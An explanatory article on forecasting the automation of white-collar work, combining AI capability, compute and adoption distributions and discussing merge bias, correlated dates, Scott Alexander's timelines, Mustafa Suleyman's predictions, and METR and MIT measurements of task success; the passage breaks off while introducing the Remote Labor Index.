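# Forecasting the automation of white-collar work from capability, compute and adoption

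## What the model forecasts and what its three requirements are

White-collar work, or knowledge work, is paid work that people do mainly with information and a computer, such as accounting, legal drafting, programming, marketing and project management. Forecasts of its automation estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will do a given share of it. One family of forecasts splits that question into three requirements: AI systems must be able to do the work, there must be enough chips and electric power to run them on all of it at an acceptable cost, and organisations must hand the work over. The forecaster gives each requirement a probability distribution, which is a range of possible dates with a probability for each, and combines the three distributions into one.

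The capability date is when AI systems can first do the work to the required standard, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The compute date is when enough computing power ("compute") exists to run them on the required amount of work. The adoption date is when organisations have handed over the required share of the work to them.

Few published forecasts have exactly this structure. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close with a simple model of the labour market. The user enters the capability of AI, the speed of adoption, the cost and availability of compute, and a guess about how much new demand greater capabilities will create. The model then estimates human employment in cognitive tasks. Other forecasters divide the question differently. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, has one distribution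 for capability and another for the delay before use; Alexander treats a shortage of compute as a reason why capability might come late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the onset of measurable effects on society, but has no separate stage for hardware.

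### Why forecasters split the question

The main reason to treat the three requirements separately is that each needs different evidence. Tests of AI systems provide evidence about capability, chip production and power supply about compute, and surveys of firms about adoption. Few people know all three areas well. As Sarma and colleagues point out, computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. So a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

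Splitting the forecast into three requirements also shows which one is limiting automation. There could be plenty of hardware but too few customers, for instance. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) say in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents, but they leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to use them. A forecast that gives only a single date for "automation" can't show that uncertainty about demand separately.

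The split is somewhat artificial because the requirements affect one another. In Alexander's example, a company that adopts computers needs an IT department and specialist software, but a sufficiently capable AI could install itself, so a gain in capability would also bring adoption forward.

### Statistical and computing terms

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% for 2034 includes the 25% for 2027, and the other 25 percentage points are the chance that AGI arrives between the two dates.

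The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2034. It is later than Alexander's most likely single scenario, which has AGI in 2031, because a quarter of the probability is on AGI arriving after 2045 or never.

Alexander's second estimate is a conditional probability, the chance of one event assuming another has happened. Once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he sees a 25% chance that it will be doing half of them within three years, and a 50% chance within ten. He calls the interval between AI being able to do the jobs and actually doing half of them the diffusion gap. Forecasting a calendar year from these numbers also requires a forecast of when the gap begins.

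Forecasters often do the joining by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random values for each uncertain input and looking at the spread of results. A computer might draw 2031 for the capability date and seven years for the gap, and record 2038. After ten thousand such draws, the year by which half of the recorded dates have fallen is the median of the combined forecast. (Adding a gap to a date is only one way to combine distributions, and the choice of rule matters.)

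Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it. A developer trains a model before releasing it, then pays for inference every time the model reviews a contract. The word "compute" covers both, but the compute requirement is mostly about inference. Training compute comes in earlier, as one of the causes of capability. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* introduces, builds on an older three-factor model called Bio Anchors, whose first factor is the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Although Bio Anchors also has three parts and deals heavily with compute, it forecasts only when the capability will arrive.

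Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its chips and finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model that Epoch AI hosts as an interactive simulation, AI can automate more tasks as effective compute grows.

### Four end points

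An end point is the condition whose arrival a forecast dates. Forecasters use at least four, and readers regularly take one for another:

- AI can do most white-collar tasks. Systems match a competent person on more than half of the separate pieces of work. Sarma and colleagues' working definition of AGI, systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, is close to this.
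- AI can do whole jobs. Systems can handle everything a position involves, including the parts that connect one task to the next. Alexander's 90% of knowledge-work jobs belongs here.
- AI does half of the work. Organisations have handed it over and the systems are running. Alexander's diffusion gap closes at this point.
- AI does all of the work. No paid white-collar work remains with people.

End points defined by what AI can do depend on capability alone. Those defined by what AI does need all three requirements to hold, so they cannot come earlier for the same share of the same work. How large a share to require is a separate choice. Davidson, for example, reserves the term AGI for AI that could easily take on every cognitive task and match a human professional at each. That definition sets the share at its maximum but does not require adoption.

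"All" is also an awkward end point because AI may never reach it. If there is no upper limit to how complex human tasks can be, AI could take over more of them every year and always leave some. Some work may also remain because of regulation, a preference for dealing with humans, or other obstacles. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists therapists and judges among those whose work is likely to be safe for now for such reasons. A forecaster who picks half or 90% instead gets an earlier date that doesn't depend on the few jobs that are hardest to automate.

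### Tasks, occupations and job loss

AI could automate most white-collar tasks without automating any whole job. Suppose every job consisted of ten equally long tasks, and AI could do nine of them. AI could then do 90% of the tasks, but a forecaster who counts only fully automated jobs would report zero.

Real jobs are less uniform than that, but the gap is still debated. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) expects AI to take over many tasks within jobs, though perhaps not the jobs themselves. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) criticizes people who predict the end of white-collar work for underrating what other people's jobs involve. It adds that AI, by increasing some kinds of output, could create more work in coordination and decision-making, in which case the tenth task would grow as the other nine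 shrink.

Experts share this confusion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say in one place that the later date includes economic deployment, and in another they attribute the 69-year gap to wording. Wording is probably the better explanation, since both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, but occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

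Tawil sets out the case for mass unemployment as three premises: AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the ones lost. The three-part model has no equivalent of the last premise, so it does not by itself forecast job loss. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Productivity per worker rises, but employment falls because customers do not buy more groceries when the checkout is automated. Where demand does expand, the same technology can leave employment unchanged or raise it.

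Old work can also disappear while people stay employed. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. "All white-collar work" could mean every task on today's list, or everything people are paid to do at a desk in the year in question, which changes as new work appears. AI could automate everything on today's list while many people still work in offices, doing things that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters rarely say which meaning they intend.

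### How much work there is

Li and Bye estimate that the United States, with a population of 342 million, has about 100 million knowledge workers, a figure they take from the consultancy Deloitte. This count is broad and depends on the definition of knowledge work, which could include or exclude a nurse who spends half the day on records.

The size of the workforce matters most for the compute requirement. Li and Bye treat an agent as one continuously running session of a model. An agent can run for 168 hours a week, against about 40 for a full-time employee, so some 24 million agents would match the hours of all 100 million American knowledge workers, and 12 million would match half. These figures account only for hours. Agents often work much faster than people, which lowers the number needed, but some of their output has to be checked or redone, which raises it. Automating the same share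 of work worldwide would take correspondingly more hardware because the workforce is larger.

### A capability claim that readers took for all three

One of the best-known forecasts of white-collar automation comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He also said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff.

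The part about human-level performance is about capability. The part about automation is ambiguous, because Suleyman did not say whether AI will only be able to do those tasks unaided or will actually be doing them in offices. His argument suggests the first reading. According to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, a report for Fortune, Suleyman cited the exponential growth of computing power and the prospect of models that write code better than most human programmers. This argument is about what AI will be able to do, and does not show that there would be enough hardware to run such models on most of the world's office work by mid-2027, or that law firms would have allowed their use by then.

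Much of the coverage added the missing requirements. Fortune's headline gave Suleyman's timetable as 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", replacing "most" with "all" and "tasks" with "work". TechRadar's *I think we're going to have a human-level performance* reported that AI would be able to replace white-collar job roles. The OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, refers to jobs in its title but tasks in its summary. Angelo's article then compared the prediction with the record so far, noting that lawyers and accountants were trying AI on targeted tasks such as document review and that a consultancy had counted about 55,000 AI-related job cuts in 2025. Those facts about adoption in 2025 could neither confirm nor refute a forecast of capability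 in 2027.

In June 2026, on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Suleyman stressed that AI would automate tasks. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated this as a retraction. CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* (2026) lists the tasks he had in mind as drafting emails, generating slide decks and routine administration. The correction was partly fair, because he had also said "tasks" in February. But emails and slide decks are much less than most, if not all, of what a lawyer or an accountant does, so he had also narrowed his claim about what AI would be able to do.

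The forecast had changed again by December. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Suleyman told a Fortune conference on 7 December that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Models must now exceed human performance rather than equal it, as in the February version, but on a smaller share of tasks and by a later deadline. This is the clearest of the three versions because it concerns only performance. One could test it by giving the same assignments to AI systems and professionals and having experts judge the results blind, but employment figures for 2028 would neither confirm nor refute it.

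## How separate distributions become one date

"Multiplying" capability, compute and adoption can mean three different calculations. If all three progress in parallel, automation has to wait for the last to arrive, so the forecaster multiplies the chances that each has arrived by a given year. If each can start only once the previous one is in place, the forecaster adds delays to a starting date. To estimate how much work AI does, the forecaster multiplies the share of work that AI can do, the share of that work that the hardware can run, and the share of that which organisations hand over.

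The choice matters because similar-looking inputs lead to very different forecasts. Multiplying three inputs of 50% could give a one-in-eight chance that AI does all of the work if they are probabilities, or a certainty that it does an eighth of the work if they are shares.

### Waiting for the latest date

Chip makers can build factories while AI developers improve their models and companies reorganise their offices. When the three happen in parallel, the end point arrives when the last of them finishes. The probability that it arrives by a given year is the product of the probabilities that each of the three finishes by that year, provided that their dates are independent, meaning that news about one would not change anyone's estimate of the others.

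Suppose the three dates are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2030 and 2040. Each requirement has an even chance of arriving by 2035, so the chance that all three have arrived by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance for all three reaches 50% when each has a 79.4% chance of having arrived (the cube root of one half). That happens 0.82 standard deviations, or 4.1 years, after 2035, so the combined median is about 2039.

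The combined distribution is narrower as well as later. Each requirement has a 16% chance of arriving by 2030, but the chance that all three will have arrived by then is only 0.4%. By 2040 the figures are 84% and 60%. The middle half of the combined distribution spans five years, roughly 2037 to 2042, compared with almost seven years for each date alone. This narrowing comes entirely from assuming that the three dates are independent.

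Most of the four-year delay disappears if one requirement is clearly the slowest. With medians of 2030 for capability and compute and 2040 for adoption, and the same standard deviations, the combined median is only about three months later than the adoption median. The delay is largest when each requirement is equally likely to be met last.

Project planners call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. The guidance also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone depended directly on 57 earlier activities. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the chance that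 all of them were would be 56%.

This rule makes sense for AI only if the adoption distribution describes readiness, meaning the date when organisations would hand over the work if capable systems and enough hardware were available. The adoption date in its ordinary sense already comes after the other two, because organisations cannot hand work to systems that don't exist. Multiplying the three probabilities would then count the same delays twice.

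### Dates that move together

The 12.5% depends on independence, which is hard to defend for AI, since a surge of investment, for example, could bring all three dates forward. For normal distributions there is an exact formula for how much this matters. If every pair of dates has the same correlation r, the chance that all three have arrived by their shared median is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(r) / (4π)

with the arcsine in radians. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026), a mathematics paper that needs the formula for an unrelated problem, credits the general version to David (1953).

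The formula follows from a simpler one for two dates, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal* (2010) gives alongside it. The probability that two dates both arrive by their medians is q = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Let p be the same probability for three dates. Because bell curves are symmetric, p is also the probability that all three arrive after their medians. The probability that at least one arrives by its median is 3/2 − 3q + p, which is the sum of the three single probabilities, minus the three pair probabilities, plus the triple probability. So p = 1 − (3/2 − 3q + p), which gives p = 3q/2 − 1/4. Substituting for q produces the formula.

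With r = 0, the probability that all three requirements are met by 2035 is 12.5%, as before. It rises to 25% at r = 0.5 and to 50% at r = 1, when the three dates are effectively one. The median of the latest date is 2039 at r = 0, 2038 at r = 0.5 and 2035 at r = 1. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about each requirement and still give probabilities for 2035 that differ by a factor of four.

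If the correlations differ, each pair contributes its own arcsin(r)/(4π). If capability and adoption have a correlation of 0.5 and compute is independent of both, the chance is just under 17%. Correlations can also be negative, for instance if developers speed up capability by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. A correlation of −0.25 between every pair would cut the chance to about 6.5%.

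The formula applies only to the year that is the median of all three dates. Other years, or dates with different medians, require numerical calculation or a Monte Carlo simulation. The formula also assumes a value for r, which nobody can measure from historical data because AI has never done all white-collar work.

Dependent probabilities can still be multiplied if each one is conditional on the events before it. At r = 0.5, the chance of capability by 2035 is 50%. If capability has arrived, the chance that compute has too is 67%, and if both have arrived, the chance that adoption has is 75%. The product is 25%, which matches the formula. A forecaster who uses 50% for all three ignores that each success makes the next more likely. The same error can affect any forecast that multiplies conditional probabilities, such as one for 2043 that multiplies ten of them.

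### Adding delays

Some steps can't overlap. A hospital may wait until an AI system exists before starting a trial of it, and a data-centre operator may wait until customers have signed up before ordering chips for it. In such cases, the forecaster starts from the capability date and adds the time needed for building hardware and for adoption.

If the capability date has a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, hardware adds 2 years with a standard deviation of 1, and adoption adds 6 years with a standard deviation of 2, the combined median is 2043 when all three distributions are normal. If they are also independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) add. The combined standard deviation is then the square root of 25 + 1 + 4, or about 5.5 years, rather than the 8 years given by adding the standard deviations. Most of the uncertainty in the final date comes from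 the capability date, which contributes 25 of the 30 in total variance.

These numbers are based on the assumption that adoption starts only after the hardware is in place. If companies prepare while the data centres are being built, only the longer of the two delays counts, and the median falls to about 2041. A realistic model might well use both rules, adding delays that happen in sequence and counting only the longest of those that overlap.

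Medians add in this example only because the distributions are symmetric. Delays usually have skewed distributions, because a project can overrun by years but cannot finish before it starts. Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* gives the example of ten similar software tasks. Each task has a most likely effort of 15 hours, a median of about 18 and a mean of 20, because a few tasks go badly wrong. The total has an 80% chance of exceeding 180 hours, the sum of the medians, and a 99% chance of exceeding 150, the sum of the most likely values. Of the three measures, only the means add reliably, giving a mean total of 200 hours.

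Means are little help with AI dates, though, because the mean date is infinite if there is any chance that AI never becomes able to do the work. The forecaster has to combine the whole distributions and take the median of the result, which will only be as good as the distributions themselves. Earlier research that Jørgensen cites found that software professionals' 90% confidence ranges contained the actual effort only about 30% of the time.

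### Scott Alexander's forecast

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (11 June 2026) gives two distributions that are a good test of adding delays. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives the diffusion gap a 25% chance of lasting under 3 years and a 50% chance of lasting under 10.

His case for the earlier AGI dates is that AI is in some sense already clever enough for most office work, and that its remaining faults, such as confusion and a lack of situational awareness, seem to be shrinking quickly. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward. A compute shortage around 2028 or a failure to find a good way for AI to keep learning on the job could push it back. He allows for dates after 2045 mostly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

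He bases his ten-year median for the gap on the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC. Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to gaps longer than ten years. He declines to give a 75% figure because by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. One of those changes is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and his median for its arrival is four years after AGI. This more capable AI therefore arrives before the first AGI has finished spreading through offices in most of the futures he imagines.

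According to a footnote, the forecast in *My AI Opinions* assumes no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Assuming no pause is a large assumption, since *My AI Opinions* also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. Without these assumptions, the probabilities for each year would be lower.

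The other footnote, on "by 2027", concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Alexander helped to write. He says that he has not changed his mind since, and that his own dates were always somewhat later than those of the group's median member. The footnote does not specify whether "by 2027" means by the beginning or the end of the year, which were about six and eighteen months away when he was writing. The end of the year seems the more natural reading.

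On that reading, there is a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 6.25%. This is a lower bound on the chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in eighteen months, or arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half years. If the probability is spread evenly between Alexander's stated points, including these cases raises the total to about 8%.

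The same problem affects the medians. Adding the median gap of ten years to the median AGI date of 2034 gives 2044, but the chance of both AGI by 2034 and a gap under ten years is only 25% if the two are independent. Other combinations again raise the chance that the gap ends by 2044, but the increase depends on how likely the various gaps longer than ten years are, which Alexander doesn't specify. If there is a 75% chance that the gap lasts no more than 20 years, the time he gives for the PC, then the chance that it ends by 2044 is about 39%, and the median end date is around 2050.

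Medians do add when the two quantities are perfectly correlated, meaning that the earliest AGI dates always occur with the shortest gaps. The table compares the two cases, using the same assumption about long gaps.

| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of | AGI date and gap independent | AGI date and gap perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2038 | 25% | 39% |
| 2044 | 39% | 50% |
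| 2050 | 50% | 57% |

The assumption about dependence matters most for the early dates, where it triples the probability. Alexander does not say which assumption he has in mind. He argues that capable AI could organise its own adoption. That would make the gap depend on how capable AI is, but an early AGI date would not necessarily mean a short gap.

In his most likely single story, which is earlier than either median in the table, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. AGI comes three years before its median, and if "late 2030s" means 2038, the gap is seven years, three years shorter than its median. Together, these differences account for the six years between 2038 and 2044. The story is consistent with the medians because both the AGI date and the gap have a long tail of late outcomes. But if the inputs are independent, there is only about a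 one-in-four chance of things moving that fast.

Adding a gap to a date also has a weakness, because the gap is measured from when AI can do 90% of the jobs and adoption starts well before that. Companies could in principle hand over half of all knowledge-work jobs to AI while it could still do only 60% of them, which would make the gap negative.

Alexander says he mostly defers to the timelines of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Two months after his post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier. Those dates are for the automation of coding at AI companies, which is a narrower milestone than the automation of 90% of knowledge work, so the update doesn't translate directly into a new number for Alexander's forecast.

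### Multiplying shares

A model based on shares avoids the problem with the starting point, because AI can take over some work before it can do the rest. The share of work automated in a given year is the product of three numbers: the share of work that AI can do, the fraction of that work that the hardware can run at an acceptable cost, and the fraction of this affordable work that organisations hand over.

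Each factor has to be a fraction of the work that remains after applying the previous ones. Suppose AI can do 60% of white-collar work and the world has enough chips to run 60% of white-collar work. Operators can use the chips for whichever tasks AI can do, so the hardware covers all of them. The second factor is therefore 100%, and the combined share is 60%, not the 36% given by multiplying 60% by 60%.

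High end points are hard to reach under this rule. For AI to do 95% of the work, three equal factors must each be about 98.3%, the cube root of 0.95. If each were 95%, AI would do only 86% of the work. For AI to do half the work, each must be 79.4%, the cube root of 0.5. The same number appears in the median of the latest date, but there it is a probability and here it is an amount of work.

Current projections of capability leave little room for shortfalls in compute or adoption. If recent trends continue, Mertens and Thompson, researchers at MIT, expect AI to succeed on most text-related tasks 80% to 95% of the time, on average, by 2029, at a minimally sufficient level of quality. Near-perfect success would take several more years. A success rate differs somewhat from the share of work AI can do, since people can check and repair failed attempts. But if we treat 95% as that share, automating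 95% of work overall would require enough hardware for all of it and full adoption by every organisation.

Economists already use the share calculation to estimate AI's effect on productivity. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that 40% of US labour income is exposed to generative AI and assumes that 23% of the exposed tasks will be worth automating. Multiplying the two shares gives just over 9%, and the model then applies an adoption rate that rises over time. The 23% is the closest match to the compute requirement, but it covers more broadly whether automating a task is feasible and profitable.

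An error in a share changes the result in proportion. The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier estimated exposure at about 20% from the same ratings of tasks. According to Arnon, the estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu left out tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%, and gave less weight to some of the others. Replacing 40% with 20% would halve the amount of work automated in every year.

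*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people or firms use AI for those tasks. It includes compute in capital and gives it no separate share. In its three scenarios for 2030, the products are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all work in the economy. Cognitive work makes up 62.4% of all work, so the 30% in the "extreme" scenario amounts to 48% of cognitive work.

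To get a date from shares, a forecaster projects each share over time and finds the year when their product reaches the end point. Korinek and colleagues project both shares along S-shaped curves that start from estimates for mid-2026 and level off at 100% of cognitive work. Their scenarios stop at 2030 and have no probabilities. Extending the curves past 2030 gives the dates in the last two columns.

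| Scenario | Cognitive work AI affects, 2030 | Part of that done with AI | Cognitive work done with AI, 2030 | Reaches half | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 32% | 20% | 6% | 2040 | 2057 |
| Substantial | 48% | 40% | 19% | 2032 | 2039 |
| Extreme | 80% | 60% | 48% | 2030 | 2033 |

Moving the end point from 50% to 95% adds about four years in the extreme scenario and seventeen in the modest one, so the choice of end point matters more when progress is slow. The dates are for work done *with* AI, including work where a person stays in charge and AI only helps. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does 50%, 75% or 90% of this work outright, depending on the scenario, and that this share stays constant over time. Under that assumption, AI alone does 43% of cognitive work by 2030 in the extreme scenario and can never do more than 90%.

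## The capability requirement: when AI can do the work

Every version of the three-part model needs either a capability date or a curve for the share of work that AI can do. Forecasters have three main kinds of evidence: the length of software tasks AI can complete, how often it succeeds on tasks from many occupations, and how often it completes a whole project. The results differ widely. In the autumn of 2025, the best models succeeded on about 65% of text-based tasks that take a person three to four hours, but on only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

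### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

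According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each model six times on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

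p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two values give a k of about 0.81, and the equation then gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough indication of how much a stricter standard shortens the horizon.

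A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

At the end of 2025, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks of that length. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

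In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer and others are more open-ended.

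The date forecast from this trend depends on the growth rate. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been about tenfold a year more recently. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic scoring) makes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending.

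The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and extrapolates at both growth rates to tasks that would take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. It assumes that the success rate will fall with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5.

| Required success rate on a one-month task | Doubling every 196 days | Growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | early 2028 | spring 2027 |
| 80% | mid-2029 | start of 2028 |
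| 99% | mid-2032 | autumn 2029 |

Raising the standard from 50% to 99% adds more than four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one.

Errors in the horizon itself matter less, because exponential growth soon exceeds them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At the growth rates in the table, a factor of 2.3 equals four to eight months of growth. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

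The same proportional increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had horizons of around 8 to 15 minutes in mid-2024, so some of the rapid growth around then may reflect the choice of tasks more than the models' progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so later growth is a better guide to progress.

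The bigger problem is that METR's tasks are unlike most office work. They are self-contained, so the human times are those of a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. A computer can also score the results, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting goals that no algorithm can check. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

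In the November update, METR tested models on some work of this kind. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Sampling tasks from many occupations

The MIT projection of 80% to 95% success by 2029 draws on a much wider range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, and wrote two realistic examples of each. They tested more than 40 models, with five attempting each example.

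People with experience of the job then rated the output from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the output without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior. The abstract refers to more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, while the body of the paper describes data on more than 11,000 tasks from an ongoing survey.

On tasks that take people three to four hours, the best models produced minimally sufficient work about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, including old and small ones, the success rate was 47% for legal tasks, 53% for management, 57% for business and finance, and 63% for office and administrative support.

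Task length made little difference. Where AI succeeded 60% of the time, making the task ten times as long lowered its success rate by less than 8 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's curves and found a slope more than three times as steep. They call METR's pattern a "crashing wave", in which AI goes quickly from failing at a task to mastering it, and their own a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually at almost everything.

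Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the required success rate changes the time horizon greatly. By late 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a week on these tasks, but an 80% horizon of about five minutes. The horizon also depends on the quality required. In the second quarter of 2024, the 50% horizon was about three hours for minimally sufficient work and nine minutes for work of average quality. For work of superior quality, the success rate did not reach 50% at any task length.

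For the typical task of a few hours, Mertens and colleagues project a success rate close to 90% in 2029. Their model raises the odds of success by a constant factor each year. Between 2025 and 2029, the success rate rises from 65% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by almost five, from 1.9:1 to 9:1. At that rate, success reaches 95% in about 2031, 99% in 2035 and 99.9% in 2041. Mertens and colleagues warn that other curves that fit the same data could give quite different results near 100%, so the last two dates are very rough.

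At this pace, AI would take nearly 12 years to go from 50% to 99% on a given task, compared with two and a half to four and a half years on METR's curve. Forecasts of near-perfect performance therefore depend heavily on which pattern white-collar work follows. The MIT tasks are much closer to what office workers do, which favours the slower estimate. But some of the slowness may come from how the work is rated. If two managers would rate the same memo differently, even an excellent memo will sometimes get a 6, and the measured success rate will rise slowly however good the models become.

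Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress will continue, although compute may become harder to scale and better algorithms harder to find. The projection may still be too low, because the newest models in their data are from the time of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, before the progress made in 2026.

The tests also make the work easier than it is in an office. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and none of the tasks involved navigating software or exchanging messages with other people. The survey probably has too many workers from occupations that are easy to recruit from, and those occupations may also be easier to automate.

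### Testing whole projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can deliver complete freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for it, mostly past work they bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

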